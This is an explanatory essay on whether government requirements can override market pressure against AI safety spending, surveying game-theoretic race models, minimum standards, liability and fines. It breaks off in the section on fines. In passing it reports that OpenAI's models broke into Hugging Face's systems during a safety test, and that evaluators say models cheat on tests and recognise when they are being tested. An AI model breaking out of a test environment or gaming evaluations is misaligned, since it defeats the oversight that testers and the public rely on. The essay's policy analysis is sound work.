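# Economic incentives for AI growth versus safety: whether government requirements can override market pressure

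## What the market rewards, what safety costs, and what governments can require

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computer chips. Each also makes some safety investment, meaning it uses money, computing power or staff time, or accepts delay, to lower the chance that a model causes harm. Market pressure, the revenue, funding or position that a company loses by moving more slowly than its rivals, discourages this investment. A company under that pressure may still make a voluntary commitment, a safety promise that it can withdraw without legal penalty. A government can set a requirement, a duty backed by a penalty or by the power to stop a release. People disagree about whether requirements can make companies invest in safety when the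 market does not reward it, and about what the drawbacks of trying would be.

### What safety consists of and what it costs

Before release, a developer tests its model on benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and has "red teams" act as attackers and look for ways to misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they decide about releases. A basic round of testing is cheap. One project's 21,730 test runs cost about $40,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

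Thorough safety tests cost more than quick ones. Testers usually cap the computing power a model may use on a task, and *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that raising the cap changes the capability they measure, so a cheap test can miss a danger. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of an evaluation company says that building a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year. That is still far less than the hundreds of millions it costs to develop one leading model, according to Bengio and colleagues. Time is scarcer than money, and some outside testers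 told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

Safeguards and security cost more than testing does. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that stop a model, or a person using it, from doing harm; security keeps the model and the machines around it under control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response. New monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and isolating the research machines brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20%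 compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause, so OpenAI took that delay alone.

Safety research mostly uses up computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's computing power among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research, with assumed starting shares of 45, 50 and 5 percent. If the company doubles the safety share to 10 percent by taking five points from customers, new models arrive on the same dates but customers get less service. If it takes the five points from research into stronger models, progress slows, but less than proportionally. In Gan's main case, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing power used for this research, so cutting its share from 50 to 45 percent leaves the pace at about 95 percent of what it was. A company can therefore, in principle, do more safety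 research without losing its place at the front if it accepts less revenue.

### Safety that customers buy and safety that they do not

Some safety spending pays for itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that offer customers a chatbot. If the bot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer model or further train one itself. Safety training by the model's provider helps every agency at once, but the provider recovers only the share of the gain that it can negotiate in access fees, so it may invest less than would maximise the industry's own profits. Tsoy limits the result to everyday errors of this kind and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

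Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes a broader commercial argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane argues that people and institutions will not adopt AI they do not trust, so strong safeguards help to sell it. This is surely true in part. But the essay also asks Congress for a law requiring safeguards, which companies would hardly need if trust brought in enough sales to cover the full cost of the safeguards.

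The market leaves a gap when a product harms people who never bought it. If a model helps a criminal make a pathogen, the victims had no part in the sale. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the company whose decision causes it. River pollution is the textbook case. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the conditions under which a market would produce enough safety by itself. Companies and buyers would both need to know how dangerous a product is, and the company would have to bear the cost of the harm through lost sales, damages or fines. But buyers cannot inspect a neural network, and its makers only partly understand it. Buyers could learn from accidents, but that works poorly when the harm is irreversible.

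*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that companies will underfund safety research because it has high upfront costs and large benefits for rivals, who can use the findings. In practice, protecting customers and protecting other people overlap. A monitor that stops a model from deleting a customer's files may also stop it from attacking a stranger.

### Why a careful company can lose

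Because of externalities, even a company without rivals would spend too little on safety. Competition gives companies a separate reason to underspend. First-mover advantage is what a company gains by arriving first, and Askell and colleagues list its sources as patents and secrets, users who find it hard to switch, and an early claim on scarce chips, data and talent. They grant that the advantage may be weak or absent in AI, because latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

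Suppose, though, that the advantage is real and two equal companies must each decide whether to test their next model fully or cut testing short and ship early. The numbers are illustrative profits, with company A's first in each pair.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A cuts testing | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B tests fully, A earns 6 by testing fully and 8 by cutting back. If B cuts back, A earns 1 by testing fully and 3 by cutting back. A therefore earns 2 more by cutting back, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cut back and earn 3 each when they could have earned 6. Neither has gained on the other, and both now sell a riskier product. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself given what it expects of the others, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

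Suppose a government fines any company 3 for cutting testing. A company then gets 5 for cutting and 6 for testing if its rival tests, and 0 for cutting and 1 for testing if its rival cuts, so both companies test. Any fine above 2 would work if inspectors caught every offender. If they caught only half, the fine would have to exceed 4. The fine enforces a common rule that binds every competitor at once, so no company loses its place by obeying it.

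Customers can give companies some of the incentive to test. If they notice when only one company cuts corners, and its profit falls from 8 to 5, Company A does best to test as long as it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to test too. Each company's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. OpenAI has written such a condition into its safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do at set danger levels. Since 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported.

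The table does not include the public's losses. If accidents hurt only outsiders, the bottom-right pair might be 7 each instead of 3. Both companies would then cut testing and earn more than 6, so they would have no problem to solve, but outsiders would bear the loss. An agreement within the industry would not help those outsiders, and the companies would have good reason to fight a rule. It therefore matters which of the two causes dominates, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one of the mathematical models of AI races, tries to measure them separately.

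Real companies also compete repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can respond to the other's last move. But Askell and colleagues note that safety is a matter of degree and that a company may not be able to tell whether its rival has kept a promise. They also ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure.

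### The instruments

Governments have nine main ways to change the sums.

- Disclosure laws make developers publish safety plans or report incidents, without setting a level of safety.
- Audits send in an outsider to check what a company reports. Evaluators now depend on companies for access, and a former researcher at the evaluator METR told Axios that they have to stay on the companies' good side.
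- A minimum standard sets a level that every developer must reach. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before a developer may use a new model even internally for anything but safety tests.
- Pre-release approval, or licensing, keeps a model off the market until government agrees. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covers a proposal of this type from a developer.
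- Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened.
- Compulsory insurance makes every developer buy cover for such payments, which gives insurers a reason to inspect the risk and charge for it.
- A tax raises the price of the risky activity itself, for example of the chips that developers train on.
- A subsidy pays for safety work whose benefits rivals and the public will share.
- Government purchasing makes safety a condition of public contracts, and so reaches only the companies that want the business.

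Fines, liability and taxes reduce what a company earns by neglecting safety, while subsidies and contracts increase what it earns by taking care. Disclosure and audits make neglect more likely to be noticed. Standards and licensing aim to prevent companies from neglecting safety at all.

### When a requirement overrides the market

For a requirement to override market pressure, even reluctant companies must first comply with it rather than ignore it or delay it in court. Their compliance is harder to observe than the passage of a law.

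Developers must then comply in substance. A developer could meet a duty to test with a test so short, or run with so little computing power, that it finds nothing. A duty to devote chips to safety research would be hard to check because, as Gan argues, outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and honest safety work can advance capability. Evaluators also told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested.

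Finally, the risk must not move somewhere the rule does not cover. A rule that covers only public release would miss risks inside the company. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often not applied safeguards to their internal use of models, and the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release. The risk can also move abroad when a company relocates to escape stricter law, or pass to a rival that the law does not cover.

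### Two starting positions

The argument that markets underprovide safety rests on both the externality and the race, and some developers now agree with it. Lehane wants mandatory national requirements, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing for the most serious risks. A company that asks to be regulated may want to escape the bottom-right cell. It may also hope to burden smaller competitors, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes its own regulator's rules or enforcement. Lehane responds to this concern by proposing that the requirements apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier.

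The opposing position also starts from an externality. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) argues that inventors capture only part of the value of their discoveries, so markets already produce too little innovation, and heavy regulation reduces it further. Legislators also tend to write rules for earlier concerns. The European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models. Rules can also block safety improvements, because companies that compete to sell coding assistants may make AI more controllable as a by-product.

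Their main historical example is nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and light-water reactors became the standard worldwide, though even at the time few people considered them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that governments should favour liability after the fact and reserve prior restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, found similar confidence in liability among people who oppose a slowdown, including President Trump.

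The nuclear case is an argument against rules that pick a design, but a much weaker one against rules that set a result and leave the method open, the kind Bryan and Teodoridis prefer. Their hope that competition would improve control along the way looks weaker after a summer in which OpenAI's models broke out of a safety test and the company halted training to catch up. Liability works only if a court can still put the harm right. Bryan and Teodoridis allow for this by citing work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in favour of holding AI back from high-risk sectors where the damage would be irreversible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which harms are foreseeable enough to justify a rule now. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed, since the best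 models improve from month to month and a major law takes years.

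## Economic models of companies racing to build advanced AI

The companies in the table above could only test fully or cut testing. Economists who model AI races let companies choose from a range of speeds and safety levels, and make the chance of disaster depend on those choices. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. The four models below are useful mainly for showing which assumptions produce a race, and which rules would slow it if those assumptions were true. They do not estimate anything from records of what developers did.

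### Teams that trade safety for speed

The earliest of the four models appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for "enmity", and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

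Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival, rather than losing to it, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ from the cut. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or choose complete safety if that number exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their hostility increases. It rises with μ, because when μ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

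Armstrong and colleagues repeated the calculation for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the five-team figures to 20, 44 and 45 percent. Surprisingly, letting teams see each other's capabilities increases the danger on average. The leader then takes full precautions if it is far ahead, but cuts them if the second team is close enough to overtake it by taking more risks. Across all possible draws of capability, the extra danger in close races outweighs the extra care in lopsided ones.

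More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

On these assumptions, a disclosure law that showed developers how close their rivals were could do harm. But the assumptions are very restrictive. Each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

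### More companies drawing on one pool

AI developers divide chips and staff between making a model sooner and making it safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above the human level. In the model, resources devoted to speed raise a company's chance of building AGI first, while resources devoted to safety lower the risk of catastrophe but delay AGI. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

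In the model, a company expects to profit from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a company that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

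In an invented example, success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and every company loses 30 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the winner can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If more companies enter, spending shifts toward speed, and the chance rises to 30 percent, the winner expects 7 − 9 = −2. Each company still prefers to win, because it expects −9 if a rival wins. But all of them would be better off if no one built AGI, which would leave each at 0. With these numbers, the winner expects a loss whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 25 percent.

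The effect of a limit on chips also depends on the cutoff. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the cutoff. In a market with few companies, extra resources can lower the risk because developers spend part of them on safety. A tax or cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry and lower it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which would conflict with ordinary competition policy.

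Bueno de Mesquita notes that the pressure to keep up with rivals can also explain why companies that are not especially public-spirited would ask for regulation.

Competition may also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that companies may hold back from deploying AI to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. They also describe a race to the bottom when moving first is an advantage, which they find is more likely when the companies' technologies are more similar.

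### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each slow down in the middle of a race, watch what the other does, and speed up again. Each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capabilities grow accordingly. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a company's top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company passes it, both companies face a hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives), which tends to increase as the company gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

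Until then, a company's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together. "Pacing" means advancing at speed g, which keeps a company level with the threshold.

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a company's speed. If both companies race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. If only one slows down, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", a constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the changing hazard does.

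- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. The danger is too small to justify the lost growth even if both companies slow down.
- If it lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria. A company paces if it expects its rival to pace, and races if it expects its rival to race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

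In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 is in the middle range. A company slightly in the lead that tries slowing down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of under 2 percent is enough to make the company race, even though both companies would prefer the equilibrium in which they pace.

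In the middle range, a government would need little force to uphold a common rule, since neither company gains by breaking it as long as it expects the other to obey the rule and notice a violation. In the low range, each company would break the rule unless a penalty outweighed the gain. The public may still have much to lose when the effective hazard is low, because the companies in this model count only their own profits.

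Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a company learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a lag L. A company that secretly races builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the other finds out, and the other never wins that lead back. Take a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3, and α, β and g as before. The formulas then give a company 0.400 for pacing and 0.345 for a race that both run from the start. Cheating brings 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 and 0.410 if the lag is 1. So a short lag deters cheating and a long one does not, and the arrangement breaks down at a lag of about 0.61. (The unit of time is the time a racing company needs to raise its capability by one unit.)

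Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by hosting an outside evaluator such as METR. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams could use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas companies that interact repeatedly can use it to detect a rival that speeds up. Frontier developers observe and respond to each other over years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to disclosure and audits.

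### The price of a month's delay

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the pressure to race. Each company splits its computing power three ways, as in Gan's study of safety research, but safety gets a fixed 5 percent and the company chooses the share for research into stronger models. The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys every company's stake. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability, although the companies also spend longer at each level.

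A company benefits from moving faster in two ways. First, a payoff that comes a month earlier is worth more by the monthly discount rate r. Second, the company is more likely to win a commercial prize, which makes up a share π of the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. That lead raises a company's chance of winning from one third to 55 percent against two rivals that are level with each other.

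Let V be the hazard the industry adds for each month it saves by going faster. A company deciding whether to speed up by a month compares three amounts.

1. It runs only one of N frontier projects, so it adds V/N to the hazard.
2. It gains r because its payoff comes sooner.
3. It takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize. When N companies are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's lead raises that by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). As a proportion of the company's expected payoff, the gain is κ(N − 1)π/N.

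The company stops speeding up when V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least the hurdle. Under a common rule, all the companies arrive together and no company's odds change. The industry also counts the whole hazard instead of 1/N of it, so the hurdle is only r.

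With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. The racing hurdle is therefore about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the 0.25 percent under a common rule. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, because e^−1.39 is 0.25. Subtracting 0.083 from that hazard lowers the chance to about 73 percent. So when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, racing companies turn down a month's delay unless it would cut that chance by about two percentage points.

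Gan's main results are these:

| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
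| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, and the common rule lengthens the takeoff period by more than four years. Few governments would order that. The last row is closer to what a legislature might consider, and there the rule reduces risk by 28 percentage points instead of 69.

The table also separates the effect of the contest from that of the externality, which in this model is the damage one company's catastrophe does to the other companies. The model leaves out losses to the public. If the prize stops depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each company first has to count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of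 the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed as one that counts all of it. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

Full publication would have the same effect on speed as the common rule. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the whole hazard its research added. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

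### Restraint by one company, and more safety research by all

If one of the three companies cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent and the others are free to respond, they slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. The share is similar for a milder cut. A company that cuts its research to 5 percent achieves 28 percent of the gain that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

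The models differ on how rivals respond when one company shows restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if the company's commitment to caution is credible. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary between the two, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals, although a large one still slows them. A voluntary promise by all three companies to keep to the common rule would fail because each would gain by speeding up again.

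A government could instead require more safety research without regulating speed. If every company must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the companies respond by racing faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. Economists see the same pattern in other settings, where people take more risks when they feel better protected. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

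The faster race cancels only part of the benefit, so a safety requirement with no limit on speed still reduces risk considerably, even in a model built to show competitive pressure. In a related set of runs, Gan increased the productivity of safety research rather than the amount, and the faster race cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the resulting reduction in risk. The 21-point fall is larger than a single company achieves by nearly stopping its research, and fairly close to the 28-point fall from a common rule limited to a year's delay.

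Gan applied these results to the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six US companies signed on September 29, 2026. The Accord provides for controls and audits but does not limit speed, so every company still faces the hurdle of 8.3 percent a month. In the model, the Accord cannot slow the race and can lower the risk only by making companies do more or better safety work. Turning the Accord into law would make the controls compulsory but still let each company choose its speed.

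The model does not cover how well the audits would work or whether they could help companies pace each other. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that auditors could do this by making internal capabilities visible to rivals. But the Accord does not require anyone to publish audit results, as Gan points out.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation published in August 2026. The figures in that example are judgments. Gan also assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for research, and then chose the value of κ that produces this result. The hurdle of 8.3 percent is therefore what companies' motives would have to be if the scenario were true, not a measurement of them. If head starts mattered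 half as much, the three companies would use 8 percent of their computing power for research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

The starting level of danger matters as much. Gan reran the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, matching Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, about 7 times the hurdle under a common rule, down from 33 times. A common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 44 percent of that reduction on average, so the externality becomes the larger cause. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent, though for somewhat different questions. If the starting chance is below about 11.8 percent, the model no longer works as set up, because discounting and the externality alone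 would push companies past the assumed research share.

The model's most awkward omission is revenue from customers, who receive whatever computing power is left over but pay nothing for it. When every company devotes 25 percent of its computing power to safety and 75 percent to research, none is left for customers, and a real developer could not cover its costs that way. The need for revenue might therefore slow research, but it might also speed it up, since customers tend to move to the best AI model. Gan acknowledges that service revenue could change the results but does not estimate by how much.

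The common rule in the table maximises the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe and its gains from better AI. A government that counted both might want a slower or faster pace than 69 months.

### Whether greater danger ends the race

The models differ most on what happens when the stakes rise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard rules out unconditional racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that companies or countries already in a race do not slow down, however large the catastrophe would be.

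The invented numbers used earlier illustrate Tan's argument. With a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, a company expected −2 if it won and −9 if its rival won, a difference of 7. If the loss from a catastrophe is 300 instead of 30, the two figures become −83 and −90, and the difference is still 7. The company bears that loss whoever wins, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan adds that smaller disasters, often called warning shots, will not deter the racers either, because the winner still takes everything.

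The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody will build the system anyway. If a company's decision to stop led its rival to stop as well, the company would compare −83 with 0, and a larger catastrophe would give it a stronger reason to stop. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating and that coming second is worth almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can observe and respond to each other, and both keep earning if they slow down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a conflicting result in 2025 at RAND, a US research organisation. They found that cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan explains the conflict in much the same way, since their players choose before the race has begun.

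The size of the danger matters only if restraint can reduce it. Today's developers seem to fall between the two cases. They watch each other closely and the market supports several of them, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than a winner-take-all contest. But each can hide its internal models for months. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader already far above the safety threshold keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

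*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, considers whether companies can trust each other to stop. It quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer that but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, two companies decide when to stop for good, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When the danger is high, a company wants to stop only if its rival will.

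If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the companies may stop immediately or keep racing until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. If it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection can make matters worse, because each company may prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is even faster. A rule that required both companies to stop on the same date would remove the advantage of stopping second, provided that each believed the government would enforce it against the other.

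## Economic models of standards, liability, insurance and taxes

Most models of AI races assume that companies will obey a common rule once it exists. Economists use other models to study the instruments that would have to make companies obey. These models show how a standard, fine, lawsuit, insurance premium or tax changes a company's incentives, and when the change is too small or in the wrong direction.

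### Minimum standards

A minimum standard rules out a company's cheapest options. One company often trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for hospitals, law firms or banks, so the standard's effect depends on which company has to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak standard on the company that adapts the model can make the product less safe than having no standard.

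In one model, a provider moves first and invests in performance and safety. A specialist then builds on the result, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, the companies take half each, and adding x units costs a company x². Each company adds 0.25 units, giving the finished product a safety level of 0.5, because any further safety would cost the company more than its half of the added revenue.

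Now suppose a law bars the specialist from selling a product with safety below 0.4, when the product's safety is already 0.5. The provider can then skip safety work, because the specialist must reach 0.4 alone or leave the market. The specialist still makes a small profit on safety, so it stays. The provider's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 (half of 0.5, minus a cost of 0.0625) to 0.2 (half of 0.4, at no cost), and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way. Lower standards change nothing, and higher ones raise safety until the companies give up on the product.

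Laufer and colleagues proved that in every version of the model with squared costs, at least one standard of this kind backfires if the companies would invest in both safety and performance without it. A standard that binds only the provider never backfires. Binding both companies gives the best result. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from safety rises to 0.25. Neither company would go that far alone, because it would pay the whole cost of its extra work and receive only half the revenue.

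Tsoy concluded, by contrast, that when a provider serves several competing companies, a minimum safety requirement for the finished product never lowers its total safety. Suppose each company wants 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 40, so each company adds 60. A minimum of 80 changes nothing, and a minimum of 120 makes each company add 80.

The two models differ in how downstream companies respond when the provider does less safety work. Laufer's specialist adds 0.25 regardless of the provider's safety level, because each unit of safety earns the same revenue and the specialist's costs depend only on what it adds. A provider that does less therefore ends up selling a less safe product, unless a law forces the specialist to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, extra safety is worth less the more of it a company has, so the downstream companies make up the difference even without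 a law. A weak standard therefore gives the provider no new way to benefit from doing less.

Tsoy also credits competition and bargaining, which Laufer and colleagues do not model in the same detail. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so customers who have to do more safety work themselves will pay less for the model. But bargaining alone cannot explain the difference in results, because Laufer and colleagues still found that the law could backfire when their two companies negotiated the revenue split after learning of it.

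Tsoy's assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since the company using it can test and retrain it. But a law firm is much less able to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Standards for severe risks should therefore apply to the frontier developer, and in both economic models, a standard on the developer does not lower safety.

A standard may not raise safety either. If the provider in Tsoy's model had to supply 70 units instead of 40, each downstream company would add 30 instead of 60, and the total would stay at 100. The standard would reduce duplicated work, but safety would improve only if the provider had to supply more than 100. A strict enough standard could also make the provider unprofitable and drive it out of the market.

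Competition among the downstream companies can partly substitute for a safety standard, because a company whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. If three companies sell moderately similar products and accidents fall in proportion to safety data, Tsoy's formulas give a safety level 29 percent above the one that would maximise the companies' combined profits, but about 9 percent below the one that would be best for the companies and their customers together. More competitors can also reduce safety, because each earns less and has less reason to invest. These results apply only to everyday errors, and competition does not similarly reward companies for protecting people who are not their customers.

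A standard can also set the resources a developer must devote to safety instead of the results it must achieve. Gan studied a regulator who sets the share of computing power that a single developer uses for safety. If the extra computing power is taken from serving customers, and the developer uses more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts lower. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services at the average level they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period. Early work matters more because the knowledge it produces lowers every later risk. The result depends on the regulator also keeping the share of computing power used for research into stronger models unchanged. When competing companies can choose that research share themselves, they respond to a safety requirement by racing faster.

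### Fines

A company that is tempted to break a standard compares what it would gain with what it expects to pay. The penalty deters it if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

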